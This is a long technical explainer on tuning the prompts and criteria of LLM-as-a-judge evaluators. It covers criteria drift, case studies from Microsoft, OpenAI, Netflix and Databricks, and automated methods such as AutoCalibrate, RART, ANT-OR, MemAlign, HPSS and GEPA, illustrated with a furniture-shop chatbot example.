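The person who sorts the mismatches should regrade them without knowing which grade came from the judge, since seeing the judge's answer can sway people. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the annotator worked without the benchmark's labels or any AI assistant. The result could confirm the original label, confirm the judges' decision or be indecisive, which corresponds roughly to the three causes above. The study also included control items, which matter because rechecking only mismatches corrects labels only where the judge disagreed with them. Measured agreement then rises, while wrong labels that the judge shared remain.

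The best sign of an unclear rule is that two raters using the same guideline give different grades. Alnasser and colleagues gave their experts and their judge the same codebook, and the experts still often disagreed with each other, a problem that rewording the judge prompt alone could not have fixed.

A judge's written rationale can suggest what went wrong, but it is weak evidence. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) studied people who revised labelling prompts without any correct labels to check against. Those who saw only the model's labels became more accurate over several revisions, but those who also saw its explanations revised their rules less and didn't become more accurate. The explanations may have persuaded people that the labels were fine.

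After each revision, the shop should rerun the judge on all the training items, including those it got right before. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a new model-written rule cut one kind of missed disease name from 7 cases to 1 but caused false marks elsewhere. The shop should also test each fix on new cases of the same problem. *Evalet* (2025) did this in a user study, with five other outputs for each problem. It ran the judge three times on each output because the verdicts varied even at the setting meant to make them most consistent.

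### EvalGen and criteria drift

All this assumes that the raters know what they want. *Who Validates the Validators?* tested that assumption with EvalGen, a tool in which a developer writes criteria and grades outputs in the same sitting. The developer can let GPT-4 suggest pass-or-fail criteria, write them by hand, or start by grading at least five outputs. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as short programs or as judge prompts. While these run, the developer gives outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that best match those grades. The score it uses is

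$$A = \frac{2c(1-f)}{c + (1-f)}$$

where $c$ is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. A report card shows the result for each criterion and for the whole set. The developer can then run the checks on the ungraded outputs, or start again with different criteria.

The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses criteria without asking anyone. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%, both with a false-alarm rate of 39%. On 84 extracts from medical calls, both systems caught only 33%, though EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. These figures are now dated, and they show little about judge prompts because five of EvalGen's seven criteria used ordinary code.

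Nine practitioners who had built products on language models spent up to 40 minutes using EvalGen to check a model that picked out well-known people and organizations from tweets. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, their answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. The main reason for low confidence was that they were still unsure of their own criteria.

Five of the nine participants showed criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades. Participants also interpreted the same words differently. One took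 "no hashtags" to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another thought it should list "Nike" without the symbol.

Nine people is a small sample. Most of them worked on a task the researchers supplied, so some of the drift may come from people learning the task. The paper argues that more time wouldn't eliminate the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. That is plausible, but a 40-minute session is too short to show it.

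Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) ran a larger test over a longer period in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 scientists to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both. The scientists' overall scores for that idea were only moderately consistent (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect). The average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. The weight that scientists gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change significantly.

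Despite the title, this is better evidence of inconsistent raters than of moving standards. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted an automatic evaluator's scoring formula to fit the first round of ratings and used it to pick ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the gain disappeared once the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea. The adjusted difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so the result is compatible with either a real gain or a loss. The study fits with part of the EvalGen finding. People may revise a list of criteria while they are drawing it up, and then weigh the criteria on a fixed list in much the same way weeks later.

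### Can raters settle their standards first?

Criteria drift is a problem for anyone who tunes a prompt to labels collected in advance. If the agents became stricter about hinted exceptions halfway through the 400 answers, the early and late labels follow different rules, and no single prompt can match both. An optimizer might even find wording that partly fits the mixed labels.

The usual reply is that raters can settle their standards before the real labelling starts. Traditional annotation projects do this with a pilot, as Kim and colleagues describe. Several people label the same items, measure their agreement, discuss the differences and clarify the guideline. They repeat this until agreement is high enough, then label the rest. The furniture shop could do the same with 40 answers that it won't use again.

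Piloting should resolve most reinterpretation, because the arguments over words such as "invent" happen early. It works less well for new kinds of failure. If a problem appears in 2% of answers, a pilot of 40 has about a 45% chance of missing it, and a pilot of 100 has a 13% chance. A later version of the chatbot may also fail in ways that no pilot could have included. So the shop should pilot first and then date each version of the guideline. When a new case requires a new rule, the agents relabel every item the rule affects, in all three sets. This takes more work than leaving old labels alone, but otherwise the shop would be tuning its judge to standards that its agents have dropped.

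### Search relevance at Microsoft

Two companies have described hand-tuned judge prompts in detail. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to grade whether a web page is relevant to a search on Microsoft's Bing. Their target labels came from people who had done the search themselves. This removes one source of label error, since an outside rater has to guess what the searcher meant.

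The researchers first tested prompts on 3,000 pairs of searches and documents from a public collection. They switched five features of the prompt on and off to make 32 versions, whose kappa with trained assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking for separate scores on topic and trustworthiness before the overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Asking the model to simulate several judges lowered it by 0.13, and describing the model as a search quality rater lowered it by 0.04. These effects were measured on one model from 2023, so a developer today would have to measure them again.

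The researchers paraphrased the best prompt in 42 ways, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 with no obvious reason why some versions did better. If the furniture shop adds a rule and kappa rises by 0.05, the gain may therefore come from the phrasing rather than the rule. Trying each new rule in a few different wordings would help to show which. Choosing the best paraphrase was fairly safe in this study. In 989 of 1,000 random splits of the documents, the paraphrase that did best on one half also beat the original prompt on the other half. However, documents from the same search could fall in both halves, so this result doesn't show how the chosen paraphrase would do on new searches.

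In production, Bing used about 2.5 million pairs of better and worse results as its target labels. On these pairs, GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate than those workers. After deployment, trained assessors relabelled a sample of the model's recent labels every week, and specialists investigated any shift in the disagreements. Large shifts were rare, and the specialists agreed with the model as often as with the assessors.

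### Grading prompts at OpenAI

OpenAI worked with far fewer labels in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers needed a judge to score replies while they trained a chatbot to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They found models more accurate on narrow questions than on a whole policy at once, so they split the policy into yes-or-no statements, each with its own prompt, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language".

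Researchers labelled 518 replies by hand. For each statement, they ran a prompt on all the replies, read the mistakes, edited the prompt and repeated this a few times. With the largest judge, the final prompts were right 93.6% of the time on average. With the three smaller judges, accuracy was 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%, so good wording couldn't make up for a weak model. The 93.6% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers measured it on the same replies they had used for tuning.

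Mu and colleagues point out that instructing human raters takes much the same work. Their raters needed weekly audits and repeated clarifications. In one experiment, some raters favored replies that gave people at risk of self-harm a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Rerunning the judge applies a prompt change to every item, but changing the raters' guidelines may mean collecting the labels again.

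People still tune judges by hand in 2026, as Kochelka and colleagues did with the prompt that lost much of its agreement on held-out items. Tools such as *EvalAssist* (2025) let a developer refine criteria on a small subset before paying to grade a whole dataset. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes judges for educational AI products that raised far too many alarms. The team revised the rubrics and changed how many judges vote on a case, and the number of benchmark cases flagged for poor output quality fell from 459 to 50. The team made both changes together, so the figures don't show how much the new wording contributed. The team also tracked how many of the worst failures its judges still caught. This check is essential because a judge can cut its false alarms simply by flagging less.

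## How can a program rewrite the grading criteria from the judge's mistakes?

The furniture shop's staff read 27 mismatches and wrote new sentences for the judge prompt. A program can do much the same by showing mismatches to a language model and asking it for better criteria. These programs differ mainly in what they show this model. Some supply only the labels, while others add the raters' rationales or similar cases that the judge got right.

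### Criteria inferred from labels

*Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version called AutoCalibrate, which starts without any criteria. GPT-4 receives a small random sample of texts with expert scores and infers the criteria the experts might have used. The program repeats this with many samples to get varied drafts of the criteria. The judge then scores texts using each draft, and the program ranks the drafts by how well the judge's scores correlate with the experts' scores.

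For each of the best drafts, the program collects texts on which the judge and the experts strongly disagreed, and GPT-4 revises the draft using a few of them. The instructions suggest changing part of the criteria, paraphrasing them more clearly, adding a missing detail, or making any other useful change. In one revision of the fluency criteria for news summaries, GPT-4 added that a summary should have the right format and not be a list of bullet points. This raised the judge's rank correlation with the experts from 0.62 to 0.64.

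Liu and colleagues tested AutoCalibrate on six datasets. Average rank correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.64 and from 0.49 to 0.53 on two sets of news summaries, from 0.34 to 0.38 on sentences written from structured data, and from 0.64 to 0.70 on checks for invented facts. The baseline was GPT-4 with no criteria in its prompt, so any sensible criteria would probably have produced part of each gain. AutoCalibrate kept about two thirds of its gain without the revision step, so drafting many versions and choosing among them helped more than correcting mistakes. In *PReMISE* (2026), choosing criteria by their fit with human preferences also raised judges' accuracy, from 65.0% to 68.6%.

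AutoCalibrate uses the same expert labels to draft, rank and revise the criteria and to make the final choice, so it has no way to detect criteria that fit those labels by chance. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) uses separate training, validation and test essays. In each of ten rounds, a model scores ten training essays, explains its scores, and rewrites the scoring guide after comparing its explanations with the human scores. The program keeps the new guide only if weighted kappa rises on 100 validation essays. On the test essays, kappa rose for four of five models on one dataset, by up to 0.47, and for two of five on the other, by up to 0.19.

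The best starting point in this study was a guide that gave little more than the scale. After tuning, it reached a kappa of 0.48 on the first dataset and 0.64 on the second, while the official guide for human raters reached 0.26 and 0.58 without tuning. Tuning the official guide raised its kappa to 0.46 on the first dataset but lowered it to 0.56 on the second. A developer who can do two runs could therefore start one from the raters' guide and the other from a bare scale.

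When Harada and colleagues' program rejects a guide, it also discards the evidence of which essays the guide would have helped. *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model on the judge's scores before and after each edit, including rejected edits, to predict how many errors a new edit would correct and how many it would introduce. The program can then try more ideas without regrading the validation answers each time. On one dataset, this raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 18.2% to 46.7%, compared with 24.1% for the best competing method, but the judge still gave the wrong score more than half the time.

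All these programs need human labels, and disagreement between judges seems to be a poor substitute. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria on which five judges disagreed most, without human labels. On SummEval's news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069, while their rank correlation with experts changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the same number of other criteria barely changed agreement among the judges, so the program had found real ambiguities, but it had no information about which reading the experts preferred.

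### Adding the raters' reasons at Netflix

Netflix's tuning program uses the raters' reasons as well as their labels, because a label can show that the judge was wrong but not why. The company tested short explanations of its recommendations, such as a line describing a film as a heartfelt holiday romance much like one the member has already watched. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* how they tuned three judges, one for each criterion every explanation must meet. They keep the criteria confidential. Each judge started from the raters' guideline, and the raters wrote a rationale for every explanation they marked as failing.

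The labels covered about 900 explanations. Experts wrote some to show a known fault, a language model wrote others to fall near the boundary between pass and fail, and the rest came from Netflix's own generator. About 54% were failures, far more than the generator normally produces. This gives the program plenty of mistakes to learn from, but the results don't show how often the judges would err on ordinary explanations.

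Kong and colleagues call their method Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning, or RART. It uses two more language models besides the judge. The meta-judge compares the judge's reasons with the raters', and the reflector rewrites the criteria. The program works as follows:

1. The judge grades the training and validation explanations with the current criteria and gives a reason for each grade.
2. The program calculates a score on the validation explanations and saves the criteria if they are the best so far. It stops early if every measure is good enough.
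3. The program collects the explanations on which the judge and the raters gave different labels.
4. The meta-judge reads the explanations that both the judge and the raters failed. If their reasons differ, the program adds the explanation to the collection.
5. The reflector reads the collection and rewrites the criteria. The program returns to step 1, and after a set number of rounds it returns the best criteria it saved.

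Step 4 catches mistakes that comparing labels would miss. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot hints at an exception and also ignores the customer's second question. The agent fails the answer because it hints at an exception, while the judge fails it because it ignores the question. The labels match, but the judge might well pass a later answer that hints at an exception and covers both questions.

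The score in step 2 is

$$s = 3C + P + R$$

where $C$ is the share of rater-failed explanations that the judge also fails, $P$ is the share of rater-passed explanations that it passes, and $R$ is the share of rater-failed explanations that it fails for the same reason as the raters. Netflix gives $C$ the most weight because members would see a bad explanation that the judge missed, whereas a good one that it rejected would only go back for revision or disappear.

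These weights would be risky for the furniture shop. Of its 100 labelled answers, 10 were bad. A judge that catches 7 of them, 6 for the right reason, and passes all 90 good answers scores 2.1 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 3.7. A judge that fails every answer, giving the right reason for 7 of the bad ones, also scores 3.0 + 0 + 0.7 = 3.7. A developer who copies the formula should choose weights according to how much harm each kind of mistake does, or require a minimum value of $P$.

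The method also depends on the meta-judge. Trained raters compared 300 pairs of reasons, and the meta-judge matched them 98.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but it is raw agreement. If nearly all the pairs agreed, the meta-judge could score this high and still miss many of the mismatches. The meta-judge and the judge also come from the same model family, so they may make the same mistakes.

Kong and colleagues compared RART with an otherwise identical program whose reflector received only the label mismatches. They ran both on eight random splits of the labels into training, validation and test sets. The results differed by criterion:

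- **Criterion 1.** RART improved the share of failures caught by more than the label-only program did, but its judge passed fewer good explanations.
- **Criterion 2.** The original criteria already worked very well, and the two programs were indistinguishable.
- **Criterion 3.** Every rewrite by the label-only program made the judge much worse at catching failures and at matching the raters' reasons. The program therefore returned more or less the original criteria. RART improved both measures and passed slightly more good explanations.

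The third result may have occurred because the reflector incorrectly inferred why the raters had failed certain explanations. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, even if that one did badly, so a wrong inference could persist. But RART's reflector also received more cases, all of them failures, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra cases from that of the reasons. The eight splits reuse the same 900 labels, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent datasets. Kong and colleagues did not compare RART with general-purpose optimizers such as GEPA.

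### The Netflix judges in use

When a judge fails an explanation, the generator uses the judge's reason as an instruction for the next draft, so a wrong reason could lead to a useless revision. Netflix allows three retries and then drops the explanation. More than 75% of explanations passed within that limit, but this is the judges' own pass rate, and retries also give bad explanations more chances to pass. If a judge misses 20% of bad drafts and its misses are independent, there is a 59% chance that it will pass at least one of four bad drafts.

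Netflix tested the whole system for five weeks on tens of millions of members. Members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more content that was new to them than members who saw none, and 0.3% more of their sessions ended with something to watch. Both differences were statistically significant. These results suggest that the explanations are useful, but they don't show whether tuning the judges helped, because no group saw explanations from an untuned system.

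Every week, at least three raters also labelled about 300 explanations, including some that had passed only after revision. Netflix scores the judge and each rater against the raters' majority label, and raises an alert if the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure. This threshold allows for weeks when the explanations are hard to grade, but it is easier to pass when the raters' scores vary more, as with the *Judge's Verdict* rule. No alert occurred during the five weeks, so Netflix has not yet tried automatic retuning in live use.

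Raters noticed problems in the weekly review even without an alert. Some comparisons paired stand-up specials that shared descriptive tags but came from very different cultural settings, and some explanations met every criterion but were still confusing. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guideline and retune the judges to it. RART can fit the criteria more closely to the raters' labels and reasons, but people still have to notice when a criterion is missing.

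### Rules from similar cases

When raters haven't written rationales, a program can try to infer why the judge got a case wrong by comparing it with similar cases that the judge got right. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ANT-OR that does this. ANT-OR labels data such as payment records and images instead of grading AI outputs, but the problem is much the same because a model has to apply a written guideline as people would.

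After each wrong label, ANT-OR finds two similar items that it labelled correctly. A language model compares the three and writes a rule that would separate them. If the rule resembles an earlier one, the model merges the two. ANT-OR keeps a rule only if at least two errors support it, which removes rules that rest on a single mislabelled item. This requirement wouldn't have protected the furniture shop, whose agents wrongly failed two answers because they remembered the same outdated delivery fee.

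In ANT-OR, three models label each item separately, and a fourth chooses among their labels after reading their reasons. When the final label is wrong, another model call decides which of the four caused the error. ANT-OR then rewrites that model's prompt using the error, a similar case that was labeled correctly, and the relevant rules. It keeps the new prompt only if the prompt improves results on the current batch.

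For example, under the first version of a rule for sorting payments by purpose, the models had to use any industry named in the merchant's name. A later version added that they should choose "Other" if the name was vague, such as one containing only "company" or "group", and the description was unclear. The final version combined both instructions. In one case, a convenience store had recorded a sale as a "personal transfer". The untuned system labelled it a transfer, while ANT-OR gave the raters' label, daily necessities.

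To test ANT-OR, Ke and colleagues built a benchmark of seven datasets with 1,500 items each. Ten professional raters first labelled about 50 items per dataset to help the team clarify the guidelines. Five of the ten then labelled each item independently. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to measure agreement among more than two raters, ranged from 0.39 to 0.84 on the six datasets where it applies. Keeping all five labels allows for items with more than one reasonable answer. For example, three raters classified a payment to a tea house as food and dining, and two classified it as leisure.

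Ke and colleagues count a model's label as correct if at least two of the five raters gave it. ANT-OR learned from 200 items per dataset and was correct on an average of 74.7% of 1,000 test items. The best competing method reached 70.2%, and the same team of models without tuning reached 65.4%. The raters scored 88.9%, but their test was easier because a rater's label counted as correct if at least one of the other four agreed.

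Averaged over the six datasets, kappa was 0.605 among the five raters and 0.592 with ANT-OR added as a sixth. This difference of 0.013 understates how much less ANT-OR agreed with the raters than they agreed with each other, because 10 of the 15 pairs in the larger group are still pairs of people. The actual gap is roughly three times as large, or about 0.04.

On the four text datasets, removing the rules lowered ANT-OR's average accuracy from 71.8% to 68.1%. Writing the rules without comparing errors with similar correct cases gave 69.5%, so both the rules and the comparisons helped. Ke and colleagues did not test the two-error requirement separately.

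### Storing past corrections

ANT-OR also retrieves similar past cases when it labels a new item. Databricks' *MemAlign*, released in 2026, relies more heavily on this approach. It keeps the original judge prompt and adds one store of general rules, which a language model extracts from the raters' comments, and another of specific cases, especially ones the judge got wrong. When the judge grades a new item, MemAlign adds all the rules and the most similar stored cases (five in Databricks' tests) to the judge's prompt.

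In the furniture shop, an agent might explain that "may be able to make an exception" sounds like a promise. MemAlign could turn this into a rule about hinting at exceptions and store the mattress answer as a case. If the chatbot later hinted at an exception for a sofa, MemAlign would give the judge both the rule and the case.

Databricks sells tools for building AI systems and measured MemAlign's performance itself. It compared MemAlign with three optimizers, including GEPA and SIMBA, on up to 50 examples from each dataset. MemAlign took about 40 seconds and cost $0.03, while the optimizers took 9 to 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. On new items, MemAlign did better at judging whether answers were correct and about the same on the other four kinds of judgment. It often exceeded 90% on the examples it had learned from, but this is a weak test because it can look up those examples.

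Databricks also compared comments with labels and found that comments had a slight advantage with five or fewer examples, but the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew. This fits the idea that raters can state in a comment a rule that would otherwise take many labels to infer. It also suggests that a developer with many labels may gain less from asking raters to explain them, though Netflix's third criterion is a counterexample.

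A second Databricks team used MemAlign on judges of data-science notebooks written by an AI system. Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, had experts grade 50 notebooks on up to nine aspects, each from 1 to 3, with a short justification. They tuned the judges on three quarters of the notebooks and tested them on the rest, rotating until they had tested every notebook. The average error fell significantly on three aspects:

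| Aspect of the notebook | Average error before | Reduction with rules and stored cases | Reduction with rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Using the trained model | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Handling missing data | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

These reductions of 74% to 89% are large, but the samples are small. Experts graded the handling of missing data only where it applied, and the published figures are consistent with as few as 19 notebooks. In that case, the total error would have been 9 points before tuning and 1 point after. On data exploration, where the experts disagreed most, the average error rose by 0.13, although this could be due to chance. Nosov and colleagues suspect that the experts' grades were too inconsistent for MemAlign to learn anything coherent from them.

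Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* sets a minimum of 10 labelled examples but recommends 50 to 100, with clear rationales and at least 30% negative examples. MLflow's *Judge Alignment*, the guide to the open-source version, lists SIMBA and GEPA as alternatives.

### Stored cases or rewritten criteria?

Removing the stored cases made almost every judge worse, although Nosov and colleagues had expected the cases to help little because 50 varied notebooks would seldom include a close match for a new one. On experiment logging, the average error rose from only 0.06 with the original judge to 0.40 with rules alone. In ANT-OR, by contrast, removing the retrieved cases lowered average accuracy by only about two points, and on payment records it raised accuracy from 92.6% to 93.5%.

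The difference may come from how the programs check their rules. ANT-OR requires two errors to support a rule and undoes a prompt change that doesn't help. MemAlign extracts its rules from comments without first testing them against labels. Stored cases may then limit the damage from an overly broad rule by showing the judge where the rule applies. This is only a guess, though, because the two studies used different tasks and models.

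Labelled examples can also help without any new rules. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), adding a fixed set of them to the judge prompt raised average agreement with human scores from 0.80 to 0.86 on the validation set. Kleinkop and colleagues compared fixed examples with rewritten criteria on their shopping conversations. One program had GPT-5.4 write twelve versions of the criteria at a time, six from scratch and six as revisions, and kept the best. Another kept the criteria unchanged and searched for a good set of examples to add.

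With Gemma 4 as the judge, rewriting worked better at first, with a median error of 0.34 points against 0.56 for the examples. After the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores, the median error rose to 1.04 for rewriting but was 0.53 for the examples. The rewritten criteria seem to have fitted the earlier conversations too closely. With GPT-5.4-nano, rewriting did better over the whole run, with a median error of 0.53 to 0.54, compared with 0.68 for a smaller version of the example search.

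Retrieving cases also slows grading. Databricks estimates that MemAlign's search adds 0.8 to 1 second per answer, or 2.2 to 2.8 hours of processing for 10,000 answers, although many searches can run at once. Rewriting the criteria takes more resources during tuning but needs no search afterwards.

Stored cases are harder to inspect, too, because the judge sees a different set for each item. They can also go out of date. If the furniture shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, a criterion that refers to the policy pages will still be correct, but the judge will learn the old limit from a stored case in which the chatbot failed for offering a return after 40 days. MemAlign lets users delete or overwrite such cases and then updates the rules drawn from them, but someone at the shop has to remember that the cases exist.

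## How do search algorithms choose among candidate judge prompts?

A program that can write new judge prompts also has to decide which ones to test, because every test costs money. If the furniture shop tried 71 prompts on its 120 validation answers, it would pay for 8,520 judge calls. The problem is to find

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P} \; A\big(J_p(V),\, L_V\big) \quad \text{using at most } B \text{ judge calls}$$

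$P$ is the set of possible prompts, $J_p(V)$ is the grades the judge gives the validation items when using prompt $p$, $L_V$ is the human labels for those items, and $A$ is the chosen measure of agreement, such as kappa.

Developers training a model's weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the errors. A prompt changes by whole words, so it has no such gradient, and a judge behind a paid service doesn't expose its weights. A search algorithm therefore has to learn from the scores of the prompts it has already tried. As with hand tuning, the winning prompt's validation score will be somewhat too high.

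### HPSS: searching over settings

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *HPSS*, treat a judge prompt as a set of eight choices:

| Part of the prompt | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1–3, 1–5, 1–10, 1–50, 1–100 | 5 |
| Worked examples | 0, 3, 5, 10 | 4 |
| Criteria | none, human-written, judge-written | 3 |
| Model answer | none, judge writes one beforehand, judge writes one while grading | 3 |
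| Explanation | none, before the grade, after the grade | 3 |
| Grading steps written by the judge | no, yes | 2 |
| Questions written by the judge for each item | no, yes | 2 |
| Order of task, rules and material | all possible orders | 6 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 12,960 combinations. HPSS (Heuristic Prompting Strategy Search) tests only 71 of them for each criterion. It starts with the MT-Bench prompt and changes one setting at a time, which takes 21 trials including the original. From these it estimates an advantage for every option:

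$$A_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{k=1}^{m_i} s_{ik}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score with option $j$ for part $i$, and $m_i$ is the number of options for that part. An advantage of +2 means that the option scores 2 points above the average option for the same part. (Scores here are correlations or kappas multiplied by 100.)

HPSS then keeps the five best prompts and makes two new versions of each per round. Four times in five it explores, changing a single setting. Each possible change gets a value $b$, which determines its probability:

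$$b = A_{new} - A_{old} + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{M_{new}}}, \qquad P = \frac{e^{b/\tau}}{\sum e^{b'/\tau}}$$

The difference $A_{new} - A_{old}$ is the expected gain from the change. The square root is a bonus for options the search has rarely used. In it, $t$ is the number of search steps so far and $M_{new}$ is how often the new option has appeared. Wen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 4 and $\tau$ to 5. A higher $\tau$ would make the choice more random.

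After testing the new prompt, HPSS updates the advantage of the option it tried:

$$A_{new} \leftarrow \frac{N A_{new} + \big[r_{new} - (r_{old} - A_{old})\big]}{N+1}$$

$r_{new}$ and $r_{old}$ are the two prompts' scores, and $N$ is the number of times the search had already explored this option. HPSS then shifts all the advantages for that part so they average zero again.

One time in five, HPSS instead jumps to the untested combination whose advantages have the highest sum, even if it differs from the current prompt in many settings. This helps the search leave a group of similar prompts that no single change can improve. (The paper's main text gives these two shares the other way round, but its algorithm and list of settings agree on one in five.)

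Suppose the furniture shop runs such a search. Its current prompt has three worked examples, asks for an explanation before the grade, and has a kappa of 0.62, or 62 points. The search has taken 20 steps. To keep the numbers small, consider only three possible changes:

| Change | Expected gain | Times new option has appeared | Bonus | $b$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ten examples | 1 − 2 = −1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 29% |
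| Drop the explanation | 3 − (−1) = 4 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 52% |
| Put the policy pages before the criteria | −2 − 1 = −3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 19% |

The search drops the explanation, and the new prompt scores 64, a gain of 2 points instead of the expected 4. The old prompt scored 62 with an explanation, which has an advantage of −1, so an average option would have scored about 63, 1 point less than the new prompt. If the search had tried dropping the explanation three times before, the advantage of doing so falls from 3 to (3 × 3 + 1) / 4 = 2.5. Shifting the advantages of the three explanation options so that they average zero raises it to about 2.7.

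### How much the guidance adds

Wen and colleagues tested HPSS on four scoring tasks: news summaries, conversations, sentences written from structured data, and stories. They used half of each dataset for the search and held out the other half for testing. Across two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the average rank correlation with human scores was 29.4% higher than with the MT-Bench prompt, in relative terms. The results for Qwen include a search over the same options without the guidance from advantages:

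| Dataset | MT-Bench prompt | Unguided search | HPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.454 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| Topical-Chat (conversations) | 0.511 | 0.650 | 0.697 |
| SFHOT (sentences about hotels) | 0.321 | 0.336 | 0.366 |
| SFRES (sentences about restaurants) | 0.241 | 0.381 | 0.398 |
| HANNA (stories) | 0.406 | 0.478 | 0.519 |

On average, the unguided search achieved about three quarters of HPSS's gain. So most of the improvement came from trying a sensible range of settings and keeping the best, which a developer can do without the formulas. HPSS still beat the unguided search on all five datasets. Its lead on Topical-Chat may be slightly inflated, because Wen and colleagues chose $\lambda$, $\tau$ and the other search settings on that dataset's validation half.

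The gains were smaller when the judge compared two answers. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 72.5% with the MT-Bench prompt, 76.7% with the best human-designed prompt, 79.1% with a prompt built by picking the best option for each part in turn, and 80.5% with HPSS.

The search cost about $8 per criterion with GPT-4o-mini, and the settings often worked on other data too. For example, the settings HPSS found for judging relevance in stories gave a correlation of 0.556 on news summaries, compared with 0.451 for the MT-Bench prompt. But few options worked well everywhere. A scale of 1 to 10 usually beat 1 to 3, and having the judge write its own answer while grading usually made the results worse. Human-written criteria improved results by only about 1 point on average, a much smaller effect than Yamauchi and colleagues found, and the best prompt for judging coherence in conversations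 had no criteria.

HPSS can keep the shop's criteria, remove them or ask the judge to write its own, but it can't write a new rule. The agents fail answers that hint at exceptions, and finding that rule requires a search that changes the prompt's wording.

### GEPA: searching over wording

GEPA, which several of the tuning programs in the previous section had as a rival, combines a model that rewrites prompts with a search that decides which prompt to rewrite next. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for any system built on language models. For a judge it works like this:

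1. **Start a pool.** GEPA divides the labels it may use into a feedback set and a selection set. The pool begins with the original prompt, which GEPA scores on every selection item.
2. **Pick a prompt to improve.** For each selection item, GEPA finds the prompts in the pool that did best on it. It drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every item and clearly beats on at least one. It then draws one of the remaining prompts at random, favoring those that are best on more items.
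3. **Run a small batch.** The judge grades a few feedback items with the chosen prompt. GEPA collects its reasoning, its grades, the scores and any written feedback, which can include the raters' rationales.
4. **Rewrite.** A language model reads all this together with the prompt, works out what went wrong and proposes a new version.
5. **Test cheaply, then fully.** The judge grades the same small batch again. If the average score improves, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set. Otherwise GEPA discards it.
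6. **Repeat.** When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The small batch in step 5 saves money because bad rewrites are never scored on the full selection set. Even so, in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, GEPA used most of its budget to score prompts for selection and only a minority for the runs that the rewriting model learned from.

Step 2 is the unusual part. Suppose the shop's pool contains three prompts, and these are their results on four selection answers:

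| | Hinted exception (sofa) | Hinted exception (mattress) | Correct delivery time | Correct referral to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | right | right | right | wrong |
| Prompt B | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Prompt C | wrong | wrong | right | right |

GEPA drops B because A is at least as good on every answer and better on one. A is among the best on three answers and C on two, so GEPA picks A to revise with 60% probability and C with 40%. A search that always continued from the best prompt would never revise C, although C is the only one that handles referrals correctly.

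With pass-or-fail labels, this rule favors good prompts only slightly. If two prompts remain in the pool and match 106 and 96 of the shop's 120 validation labels, GEPA picks them about 52% and 48% of the time. The rule mainly keeps the search varied, and getting a good prompt depends mostly on the final choice in step 6.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B. GEPA's selection raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, compared with 54.9 when the program always improved the best prompt and 54.0 when it kept the best four. On six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, while the earlier optimizer MIPROv2 reached 58.7. The tasks included mathematics, question answering and protecting private information, but not judging.

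### GEPA on judges

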